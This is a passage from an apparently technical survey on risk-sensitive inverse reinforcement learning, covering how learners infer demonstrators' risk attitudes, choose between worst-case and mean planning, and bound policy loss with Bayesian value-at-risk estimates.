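At a 10% risk, the three make the same choice for every length of detour. If the detour always takes 20 minutes, changing only the probability doesn't distinguish them either, because all three accept the detour when the risk is above 10% and refuse it below 10%.

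The difference matters in a new task. Suppose the car is stuck, and the driver can get out only by hitting a post, which would do the same damage as a collision, or by waiting 100 minutes for help. The first driver would wait, and the other two would hit the post.

The learner can tell the drivers apart by offering different detours at two collision probabilities. A risk-neutral driver's longest acceptable detour is proportional to the probability, so it triples when the risk goes from 10% to 30%. Suppose a driver accepts a 19-minute detour to avoid a 10% risk but refuses a 50-minute one to avoid a 30% risk. If the driver were risk-neutral, the first choice would imply that a collision is worse than a 190-minute detour, and the second that it is less bad than a 167-minute one. These contradict each other, so the driver can't be risk-neutral. The learner needs another question, such as a 37-minute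 detour at 30%, to distinguish the second driver from the third.

When choices are noisy, evidence builds up more slowly. Suppose the learner initially gives the first two drivers in the table equal probability and uses a softmax model with β = 0.1. A hundred choices at a 10% risk leave the probabilities at 50% each. At a 30% risk, the risk-neutral driver refuses a 50-minute detour 27% of the time and the risk-averse driver refuses it 73% of the time. One refusal raises the probability that the demonstrator is the risk-averse driver to 73%, and three raise it to 95%.

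Some tasks can't distinguish between attitudes to risk. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) points out that if there are only two possible costs, everyone prefers the action with the lower chance of the higher cost. The learner needs at least three cost levels, which the detour problem has: no cost, the detour and the collision.

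Even a learner that knows the reward may be unable to determine the attitude. If a person takes €50 for certain over an even chance of €0 or €150, and U(0) = 0, the learner can conclude only that U(50) is at least half of U(150). This rules out a linear utility but leaves many curved ones. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can persist in a single environment even if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly, and that it can cause serious errors:

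- After a change in the transition probabilities or the reward, two utilities that fit the demonstrations equally well may have no optimal policy in common, so one of them gives the wrong prediction.
- A policy that is almost optimal under one may lose at least 1 under the other, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to the number of steps.
- The two may also disagree by 1 about how valuable a policy is to the demonstrator.

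Lazzati and Metelli prove that such cases exist, which leaves open how common they are.

Demonstrations from several environments help because each environment makes the demonstrator compare different sets of possible returns, which adds a constraint on U. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility is unique if the learner sees all the demonstrator's deterministic optimal policies for every possible reward function and set of transition probabilities. No real dataset comes close to this, but a few well-chosen environments may rule out most of the alternatives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If the transition probabilities differ enough across the demonstrations, what the learner infers can transfer to a new environment even if the reward remains partly unidentified.

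### When the attitude is unknown

A learner can ask a person to make choices in order to infer both their costs and their attitude to risk. In Cheng and colleagues' method, the learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each a cost function paired with a risk measure. It sets the probabilities involved in a choice, observes which action the person prefers, and uses the answer to design the next question. Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two different candidates on the list, there is a question for which they predict different choices. Random questions eventually identify the right candidate, but in simulations, questions designed to separate likely candidates identified it much faster.

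This approach requires that the learner control the questions, that its list of candidate risk attitudes include the person's own, and that the person always give the optimal answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest using it for automated financial advice, since advisers already give clients questionnaires. But the answers can mislead the learner if the person has a fallback it doesn't know about. If a client can always get €30 elsewhere, a 50% chance of €100 and otherwise nothing is effectively a 50% chance of €100 and otherwise €30, so even a risk-averse client might prefer it to a certain €50. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) shows that choices among gambles then give only a lower bound on the person's risk aversion.

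The learner can instead infer reward and risk attitude jointly from ordinary demonstrations, as Singh and colleagues do. This doesn't require interrupting the person, but the demonstrations must vary enough in both probabilities and stakes. Lazzati and Metelli call joint inference the most challenging version of the problem and solve only the version where the reward is known. Adding risk aversion also makes a model harder to refute. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) proves that the set of action sequences that can be explained as rational grows with risk aversion, so a good fit is weaker evidence for a very risk-averse model than for a nearly risk-neutral one.

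A third approach is to average over several attitudes. The learner computes a reward posterior for each attitude ρ and weights it by that attitude's own posterior probability:

P(R | D) = Σ_ρ P(R | D, ρ)·P(ρ | D)

This needs a list of risk attitudes, a prior over them and a separate planning calculation for each. Cheng and colleagues weight their candidates in a similar way. Each candidate's weight falls exponentially with the total regret the person's answers would have under that candidate, and the weights concentrate on the true candidate as the person answers more random questions.

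If the attitudes predict the same choices, those choices can't show which attitude is right, and the result of averaging depends on the prior. Suppose the learner has seen only choices at a 10% collision risk and gives equal probability to the first two drivers in the table. The average cost of a collision is then 120, so a learner that uses the mean waits 100 minutes to avoid hitting the post. With a prior of 30% for the risk-neutral driver, the average is 88 and the learner hits the post. The advantage of averaging over choosing one attitude is that it keeps both possible costs, 40 and 200, in the posterior, where a cautious learner can take them into account.

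The best method depends on the purpose. Joint inference is often enough for predicting a person in familiar conditions, because explanations that fit the same choices also give similar predictions there. These predictions may differ in new conditions, so it makes sense to ask the person if possible and otherwise to average over the explanations.

### Inferring an attitude and copying it

A learner can infer that a demonstrator is risk-averse without adopting that risk aversion itself. In the verge example, a learner that correctly modelled the driver as risk-averse still stayed in its lane unless it also planned with the driver's risk measure.

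Some methods try to reproduce the demonstrator's attitude to risk without inferring it. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a policy trains against an adversary that looks for a cost function under which the expert does better. The policy learns to visit states and take actions about as often as the expert does. This is enough to match the expert's mean cost, but the tails of their cost distributions may still differ a lot. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove that if the policy's and expert's visit frequencies are within a distance δ of each other, the CVaR over the worst share α can differ by δ/α, which is 20δ for the worst 5%.

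The RS-GAIL method looks for the policy with the lowest mean cost among those whose CVaR is no worse than the expert's. The earlier method of Santara and colleagues does not take the expert's CVaR into account. In a noisy pole-balancing task, the expert scored −479 on a combination of mean and CVaR, where lower is better. RS-GAIL scored −425, the method of Santara and colleagues −398 and the standard method −350. In a noisy pendulum task, RS-GAIL again did best, but its score of 1,616 was far from the expert's 362.

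Matching the mean and one CVaR still leaves much of the expert's return distribution unconstrained. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore try to match the whole distribution. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. If this distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε, and for any α, the CVaRs over the worst share α of returns differ by at most ε/α. The learner's policy has to depend on the reward collected so far. In one three-step example, every policy that doesn't depend on it produces a return distribution at least 0.5 away from the expert's. The main version of the method requires a known reward function, and a more demanding version tries to match the distributions under every possible reward function.

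Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to recover randomness in the reward itself. They learn a distribution of rewards for each state and action under which, as far as possible, the expert's returns are at least as good as the learner's at every quantile. In nine out of ten runs in a small grid world, a risk-averse agent chose a goal with a reliable reward over one with a variable reward. The method recovered the high average reward at both goals and the variance at the variable one. A Bayesian method that matched only averages did not recover the variance.

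The analyst chooses the risk measure, by default CVaR over the worst 5% of returns, so this method doesn't infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The variance it infers is outcome risk rather than reward uncertainty, and it depends on the chosen measure, because a risk-neutral agent with a slightly lower average reward at the second goal might have behaved the same way. Wu and colleagues report that the results don't depend much on the risk measure as long as it is reasonably close to the expert's, and they leave learning it from demonstrations to future work.

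A learner should copy a person's attitude to risk when it acts on that person's behalf, the person will bear the consequences, and the attitude is a considered preference. For example, an automated adviser shouldn't give a cautious client a volatile portfolio just because its mean return is higher. A self-driving car also needs to model other drivers' attitudes to risk to predict what they will do, regardless of how much risk it takes itself.

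The case for copying is weaker when the caution comes from a mistaken belief or a limited ability. The participant who stayed six car-lengths behind may have overestimated the chance that the car ahead would brake, or known that their reactions were slow. A learner that knows the true probability and brakes faster doesn't need to keep the same distance. The case for copying is also weaker when the demonstrator is reckless, especially if other people share the danger. Lacotte and colleagues suggest, as future work, a learner that can set its risk profile relative to the expert's, so that it can deliberately be more risk-averse than the expert.

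## Choosing what the learner should be cautious about

A learner that is cautious about reward uncertainty compares how well a policy does under different reward functions. Its designer first has to choose what to measure, and there are three common choices:

- Return is the policy's expected total reward. Caution about return guards against low totals, whatever their cause.
- Policy loss is the best policy's return minus this policy's return. Caution about policy loss guards against missing something much better.
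- Baseline regret is this policy's return minus the demonstrator's, so higher values are better despite the name. Caution about baseline regret guards against doing worse than the demonstrator.

Suppose two reward functions fit the demonstrations. Policy a earns 10 under the first and 2 under the second, policy b earns 8 and 5, and the demonstrator's policy earns 9 and 2.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst case |
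|---|---|---|---|
| Return of a | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Return of b | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy loss of a | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy loss of b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Baseline regret of a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline regret of b | −1 | 3 | −1 |

A learner that optimises for the worst case chooses b if it measures return or policy loss, but if it measures baseline regret it chooses a, which never does worse than the demonstrator.

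A learner that is cautious about return can end up choosing based on a hypothesis under which every option does badly. If we add a third hypothesis, under which a earns −50 and b earns −51, the worst-case return now favours a by one point. A learner that is cautious about policy loss still picks b, since b's largest loss is 2 and a's is 3.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer policy loss for a similar reason. Their learner knows only an upper and a lower bound for each reward, and it picks the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. If that loss is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward function is true. Regan and Boutilier compared this rule with maximizing worst-case return on 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and five actions. The learner could also ask whether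 a particular reward was above some threshold. Minimizing the largest possible loss produced policies much closer to the true optimum than maximizing worst-case return did.

That measure, distance from the optimum, favours their rule because it is the same as policy loss. But except in the early stages, their learner also did better on worst-case return, because it asked more useful questions. On average it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions, when about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards was left. The remaining uncertainty didn't affect which policy was best. However, the exact calculation takes so much computing time that it is feasible only for small problems.

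Policy loss also has the odd property that adding an option the learner doesn't pick can change its choice. For example, adding a policy c that earns 13 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2 makes the largest losses 3 for a, 5 for b and 5 for c, so the learner switches from b to a.

Baseline regret avoids this because it always compares the learner with the demonstrator. However, the standard is easy to meet if the demonstrator performs poorly, and the method requires an estimate of what the demonstrator would earn. Brown and colleagues estimate this from the features accumulated in the demonstrations. BROIL can use either return or baseline regret, and the two lead to different routes in the same grid world.

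### Offsets and scales

Subtracting 10 from every return under hypothesis 1 changes no preference within that hypothesis, since a is still better than b by 2. But a now earns 0 and 2 under the two hypotheses and b earns −2 and 5, so the higher worst-case return switches from b to a. Policy loss and baseline regret stay the same, because the 10 cancels when the learner subtracts one return from another.

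Demonstrations can't determine the offset because, in the softmax model, adding the same number to the Q-value of every action leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as Bajgar and colleagues note. The offsets in a posterior therefore come from the prior and from how the designer defined the features. A learner that maximizes worst-case return bases its decision partly on these offsets, which more demonstrations can't correct.

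Policy loss still depends on scale. If every return under hypothesis 1 doubles, b's loss there rises from 2 to 4, while a's largest loss is still 3, so the choice flips from b to a. The posterior mean has the same weakness. With equal probabilities, b has the higher mean return before the doubling (6.5 to 6), and a has the higher one afterwards (11 to 10.5). In work on preference elicitation, Boutilier (2003) warned that averaging over uncertain utility functions makes decisions sensitive to how each function is represented.

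In the softmax model, larger rewards make choices more consistent, but so does a larger β. The choice probabilities depend only on β times the rewards, so doubling the rewards and halving β leaves them unchanged. The learner can therefore infer the scale of the rewards only relative to the β that the designer assumed.

The usual remedy is to normalize the weights, for example by making their absolute values sum to one, as Brown and Niekum do. This keeps a hypothesis from dominating merely because its weights are large. The choice of normalization is a convention, though, and it can decide the outcome. In the commuting example, the shortcut saves 5 minutes and adds an average of 0.08 near-collisions per trip. Suppose a near-collision is as bad as either 50 or 80 minutes of travel. At 50, taking the main road loses the equivalent of 5 − 0.08 × 50 = 1 minute. At 80, taking the shortcut loses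 the equivalent of 0.08 × 80 − 5 = 1.4 minutes.

| What has the same value under both hypotheses | Loss on the main road (if 50) | Loss on the shortcut (if 80) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a minute | 1 | 1.4 | main road |
| a near-collision | 0.0200 | 0.0175 | shortcut |
| the sum of absolute weights, with time in minutes | 0.0196 | 0.0173 | shortcut |
| the sum of absolute weights, with time in hours | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | main road |

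Each road has no loss under the other hypothesis, so the learner picks the road with the smaller number whether it minimizes its largest loss or its average loss over equally probable hypotheses. In the last two rows, the choice depends on whether the designer measured time in minutes or hours. Fixing the value of a minute makes sense if the designer believes the hypotheses differ only in how bad near-collisions are, but no choice between roads could confirm that belief.

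Other papers use other conventions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) give every candidate reward function the same mean and the same standard deviation under a reference policy. As they point out, the values of these two numbers don't affect which policy is best. But requiring all candidates to share one standard deviation matters, because it rules out the possibility that the person cares much more about the task under one hypothesis than under another.

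### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered the offset problem in their work on inverse reward design. Their method assumes that an engineer who writes a reward function has particular situations in mind. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and the robot drives through it.

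The method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that engineers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

Here w* is the list of true weights, w̃ is the list the engineer wrote, and φ̃ is the list of feature counts a robot optimizing w̃ would accumulate in training. The parameter β measures how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w*. Alice's training map has no lava, so every possible weight on lava explains her written reward equally well. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior.

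The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward function the engineer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of these reward functions. The other works out how the robot would behave in training with the written reward, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if given β demonstrations of that behaviour.

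To plan, the robot samples several weight vectors from the posterior and looks for the path with the best worst-case reward. It can take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step, which is more pessimistic. Suppose red floor is worth −5 and blue floor 0 under one hypothesis, and the reverse under another. A path over one tile of each earns −5 under either hypothesis, but the step-by-step version scores it at −10. The step-by-step version still worked much better in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because different samples can supply the worst case for different terrains, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that gets every terrain's worst case right.

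The worst case also needs a reference point. If the features are defined so that one of two actions has zeros everywhere, a worst-case planner always picks that action unless the other is better under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

- The starting state. A robot that is very unsure then tends to stay where it is.
- The average feature counts from training. The robot then falls back on behaviour like that in training, so this works much like baseline regret.
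- A logarithm of the summed exponentiated rewards of all possible paths. This is a smoothed version of the best available return, which makes it similar to policy loss.

The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were alike, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

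They tested the method in Lavaland, a set of grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, each terrain had its own feature. In another, two sensors gave the same reading for every terrain in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A harder version replaced the terrain labels with 50 noisy measurements, so the engineer had no feature for lava.

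In the two simple versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, unlike a robot that took the written reward literally. In the hard version, it did about as well when the written reward was a linear function of the raw measurements, but worse when the reward used a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The training behaviour then depended on the classifier's labels, which aren't a linear function of the measurements, so the robot had to both find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

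These experiments measured only how often the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, a drawback of caution that this measure leaves out. They expect asking the engineer follow-up questions to be an important part of the solution.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined such questions with cautious planning. The learner collects a batch of environments and shows a person several reward functions. For each environment, the person picks the function that produces the best behaviour. In simulations, a program that knew the true reward answered in the person's place, and the learner identified that reward after 10 to 30 belief updates. An earlier method with a single environment came close to optimal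 behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward.

Liampas also found that while the learner was still unsure of the reward, its cautious planner took more predictable routes but earned much less reward than a planner that used the mean. The gap closed only when the learner was almost certain of the reward and no longer needed the caution. Liampas calls this problem "blindness to success", in which the agent stays in safe states and ignores its goal.

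The best planning rule Liampas tested subtracts the variance of the reward across hypotheses from its mean. This rule can be worse than overly cautious, because it can prefer an action that earns less under every hypothesis. Suppose an action earns 0 under one hypothesis and 10 under another, and the two are equally likely. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so it scores −20, and the rule prefers an action that earns −1 under both hypotheses.

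### Why worst-case planning is too conservative

Worst-case planning treats every hypothesis in the set the same way, whether its probability is 50% or one in a million. When the set is a random sample from the posterior, the sample size also affects how cautious the learner is. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% appears in about 10% of samples of size 10, 63% of samples of size 100, and nearly all samples of size 1,000. A designer who draws a larger sample to improve accuracy therefore also makes the learner more cautious.

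Planning for the worst case can produce absurd behaviour. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They also contrast a car that encounters an unknown object in the road with a robot vacuum that encounters an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. A worst-case planner treats both situations as potential disasters, but the stakes are high only for the car.

Liu and colleagues keep the worst case but narrow the set of hypotheses. They start with a written reward, which they call a proxy, and a reference policy. The set contains every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If every candidate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, the worst-case return of a policy is

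r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(D − G²)

where G is the policy's return under the proxy, normalized in the same way, and D measures how much the states and actions it visits differ from those of the reference policy. A policy with G = 2 and D = 13 scores about 0.5 if r = 0.9, but about −1.9 if r = 0.4. The reference policy itself scores 0, so with the weaker correlation the learner would rather stay with the reference. Because every candidate gives the reference policy the same return, the formula amounts to a worst-case baseline regret, with the reference policy in the demonstrator's place.

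Policies trained on this objective had better worst-case returns than those of an earlier method, and stayed competitive on the true reward, in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, and in language model training. But the correlation does not constrain the reward in places that the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

To reduce the remaining conservatism, Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the learner's hypotheses to weighted sums of known features. This version did best when the worst case came from those features, but it lost its advantage when the test included features missing from training. A smaller set of hypotheses makes the learner less conservative but leaves it unprotected against whatever the designer excluded.

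### The case for maximizing the posterior mean

Expected utility theory provides an objection to any caution beyond maximizing the mean return. Its basic rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states it, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the reward function is already a utility function, meaning that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected return. The rewards then include everything the person feels about bad outcomes, and the learner should average over uncertainty about the reward function as it would over any other uncertainty about how good an action is. If hypothesis 1 has a probability of 80% in the original example, action a has a mean return of 8.4 and action b has 7.4. A learner that picks b because of the worst case gives up 1 on average, by the person's own standards.

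The objection doesn't apply directly to a person who judges gambles by the average of the worst fifth of outcomes, because that person's rewards aren't utilities in this sense. But the person's dislike of chance doesn't by itself justify making a learner cautious about what it doesn't know.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, try to fit both kinds of caution into a utility framework. They use a single curved function, U(x) = e^(kx)/k, where a negative k makes the learner risk-averse. The designer can apply it in either of two places:

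- to the return of each run, before averaging over runs and hypotheses, which maximizes E_h[E[U(return) | h]];
- to the expected return under each hypothesis, before averaging over hypotheses, which maximizes E_h[U(E[return | h])].

With k = −0.2, consider an action that earns 0 or 10 with equal chance. If the uncertainty comes from luck under a known hypothesis, the action is worth as much as a guaranteed 2.8 by the first formula and a guaranteed 5 by the second. If it comes from not knowing which of two hypotheses is true, the action is worth 2.8 by both. Only the second formula separates ignorance from luck. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis prefer it for uses such as self-driving cars, where they think most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

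The first formula answers the objection because it is ordinary expected utility with U(return) as the utility. The second doesn't, because it gives different values to two gambles with the same probabilities and prizes, and the designer still has to explain why. Its ranking can also change when a constant is added to all the returns under one hypothesis. With k = −1 and equal probabilities, it ranks b above a in the original example, but a above b after 10 is subtracted from the returns under hypothesis 1.

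The experiments do little to settle the matter. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis studied uncertainty about an environment's rewards and about how it works. In a grid world, the risk-averse and risk-neutral learners behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the learner with k = −0.001 was overly cautious, while those with −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral one. In theory, values of k nearer zero should mean less caution, so the difference probably came from something other than risk aversion.

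### Reasons for extra caution

One reply to the objection is that rewards lack a common scale. Averaging over hypotheses requires deciding how much a unit of reward under one is worth under another, and the commuting table shows that this decision can determine which road has the better mean. This weakens the case for the mean but doesn't strengthen the case for caution, because worst-case policy loss and CVaR also need a common scale, and applying them to return requires a common offset as well. Designers should therefore state their normalization and check whether the chosen policy changes under other reasonable ones.

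A better reply is that the posterior may be wrong. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated mean tends to pick one whose mean it has overestimated. Bajgar and colleagues found some evidence that caution helps with this in an experiment on 100 random grids. They compared policies that maximize the posterior mean with policies that maximize CVaR over the worst 10% of hypotheses, using three ways of computing the posterior. The scores are returns under the true reward, scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best one.

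| Posterior | Policy for the mean | Policy for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, an accurate but slow sampler | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues' faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL, an overconfident approximation | −22.2 | 36.7 |

With the overconfident posterior, the policy for the mean did worse than acting at random, and caution improved it by almost 59 points. With the other two posteriors, caution made little difference. An accurate posterior without caution did far better than a bad posterior with caution, so improving the posterior should come first if possible. Caution also helps only if the truth is in the posterior's bad tail. In the verge example, where the learner wrongly assumed a risk-neutral driver, even considering only the worst hypothesis didn't help.

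The remaining reply is that some harms can't be undone. Suppose a robot can cross an unfamiliar floor or go around it. Crossing gains 10 if the floor is harmless and does permanent damage worth −30 if it isn't, while going around earns 0. With a 20% chance of damage, crossing has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so a robot that plans with the posterior mean crosses. But if the robot can first ask a person, which lowers its reward by 1, asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. A risk-neutral robot would therefore ask, provided it accounts for what it may learn.

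Planning with the mean leaves this out. *EUBRL* (2025) explains that a fully Bayesian learner plans over its own future beliefs, whereas planning on an average model holds the belief fixed. So the possibility of permanent harm is mainly a reason to plan for learning. If the robot can't ask, the −30 already includes the permanence of the damage, and counting it again needs a separate argument. However, full Bayesian planning is usually intractable, and a cautious rule can be a substitute that takes little computation.

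Whether it is a good substitute depends on what the rule measures. A robot cautious about return never asks, because the worst-case return is −30 for crossing, −1 for asking and 0 for going around. A robot cautious about policy loss asks, because the largest policy loss is 30 for crossing, 10 for going around and 1 for asking.

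## Bounding how much a learned policy may lose

A learner can't calculate its policy loss, which is how much worse its policy is than the best one, because it doesn't know the true reward function. It can calculate the loss under each reward function it considers plausible, and Brown and Niekum use these losses to put an upper bound on how much a policy may lose. Their example is a hospital robot that learns to lift patients by watching people do it. The hospital would want to know this bound before using the robot. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

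The method evaluates a policy equally well whether a programmer wrote it by hand or another algorithm learned it.

### Earlier bounds from feature counts

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's is w·(μ_D − μ_π), where μ_D and μ_π are their expected feature counts. Suppose the demonstrator accumulates 7 units of grass and 3 of mud, and the learner 5 of each. If the absolute values of the weights sum to one, the learner's expected return can be at most 2 lower than the demonstrator's, because the worst possible weights put all the weight on a feature with the largest gap. Brown and Niekum call this the worst-case feature count bound and use it as a baseline.

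It requires no inference about the reward, but its weakness is that it therefore guards even against reward functions that the demonstrations make very unlikely. It bounds policy loss only if the demonstrator is optimal. The learner must also estimate the demonstrator's feature counts from complete runs, and the estimate may be poor if there are few runs.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, can account for that estimation error. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used it in 2004 to work out how many demonstrations are enough for a learner that matches feature counts. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire later proved that, for k features, a loss of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ requires no more than

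m = 18·ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's formula has 2k in place of 18, so the later result is an improvement only when there are more than nine features.

Both formulas require impractically many demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) calculates the numbers for a set of small grid worlds. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires 1.6 million demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 3.7 million. Even a loss of at most 0.5 requires 65,000 and 146,000, respectively.

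### The value-at-risk bound

Brown and Niekum's procedure replaces "every possible reward function" with "most of the reward posterior". It takes a policy, a quantile level α and a confidence level 1 − δ:

1. Draw N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the posterior by MCMC, using the softmax demonstrator model and normalized weights.
2. For each R_i, compute the given policy's loss, Z_i.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest, giving Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N.
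4. Return Y_k, with k large enough that Y_k is at least the α-quantile of the loss with confidence 1 − δ.

The sampler has to find the best policy for each R_i anyway, so computing the losses adds little work.

Choosing k takes some care. Suppose a learner is considering the shortcut in the commuting example, and a near-collision is as bad as c minutes of travel. The shortcut then loses 0.08c − 5 minutes when c is above 62.5, and nothing otherwise. Ten draws of c give losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2, 3, 4.6 and 7. The seventh loss, 2.2, is a natural estimate of the 70% quantile, but it could easily be too low. The largest loss is safer because it falls below the true 70% quantile only if all ten draws do, which has probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. So 7 is an upper bound on the quantile with 97% confidence, whereas 4.6 would be one with only 85% confidence.

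The same reasoning works for any N. Each draw falls below the true α-quantile with probability α, so the number of draws below it has a binomial distribution. Y_k is at or above the quantile as long as no more than k − 1 draws fall below it:

P(quantile ≤ Y_k) = Σ C(N, i)·αⁱ(1 − α)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, k − 1

The learner uses the smallest k for which this is at least 1 − δ. For large N, the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α), which leads to Brown and Niekum's formula:

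k = ⌈Nα + z·√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

Here z is the (1 − δ)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for 95% confidence, and the brackets mean rounding up. For the 95% quantile with 1,000 draws, Nα is 950 and the square root is 6.89, so k = ⌈950 + 11.34 − 0.5⌉ = 961.

The formula is slightly too optimistic because Brown and Niekum sum the binomial probabilities from 1 to k instead of from 0 to k − 1. Correcting this changes the −½ in the formula to +½. The table compares their index with the exact binomial calculation for the 95% quantile at 95% confidence.

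| Draws | Index from the formula | Exact confidence at that index | Smallest index that reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 (doesn't exist) | – | none |
| 100 | 99 | 96.3% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 961 | 94.0% | 962 |

A valid bound requires at least 59 draws. With 20, even the largest loss has only a 64% probability of exceeding the quantile. The formula returns an index with as few as 28 draws, where the true confidence is only 76%, so for small samples it is better to use the binomial sum directly.

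All of this assumes independent draws. Successive draws from a Markov chain are not independent, because each reward function is a small step from the one before. Doss (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, observes that researchers almost always report such quantiles without estimating the simulation error, and that any estimate has to account for the dependence. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps in their grid worlds, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves about 495 draws. Keeping only every 20th step reduces the dependence but doesn't guarantee independence.

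A better remedy is to estimate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would give the same accuracy. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) estimates it separately for the quantile being used, because a chain that estimates the mean well can still estimate a tail badly. If 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of only 100, the safety margin above the 950th loss grows by a factor of √10, from 11 places to 36, and the learner should use roughly the 986th loss instead of the 961st.

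### How the bound performed

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grid worlds. Each cell had one of eight terrains, and the agent moved in the intended direction 70% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The demonstrations were 100-step runs of the optimal policy, and the learner assumed an almost perfect demonstrator (β = 100). They compared their bound with Syed and Schapire's on policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for which both bounds are valid.

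| Bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| VaR, 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to get down to 0.94. It is even weaker than the table suggests. With these weights and one terrain per cell, the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, so at a discount factor of 0.9 no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A bound of 47.53 therefore says nothing, and it would take more than 200 demonstrations to bring it below 10. (With the settings that Brown and Niekum describe, the formula gives about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59, but that is above 10 as well.)

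In another test, they replaced the optimal policy's action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds still held in over 95% of trials. After only one demonstration, the bounds became less accurate as the policy got worse, except for the one at the 99% quantile.

A driving simulation tested whether the bound could rank policies when there was no "true" reward function to compare with. The car was faster than the surrounding traffic and could change lanes or stay in its lane. The learner saw one 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. It then evaluated three policies, and the results were averaged over 20 repetitions.

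| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | VaR bound (95% quantile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, but the feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last, behind one that hits cars on purpose. The largest gap in feature counts is in lane use, because the demonstrator used all three lanes and the safe policy mostly used one. Collisions are too brief to produce a gap that large. The posterior gives lanes less weight than collisions because the demonstrator kept changing lanes but always steered around the cars.

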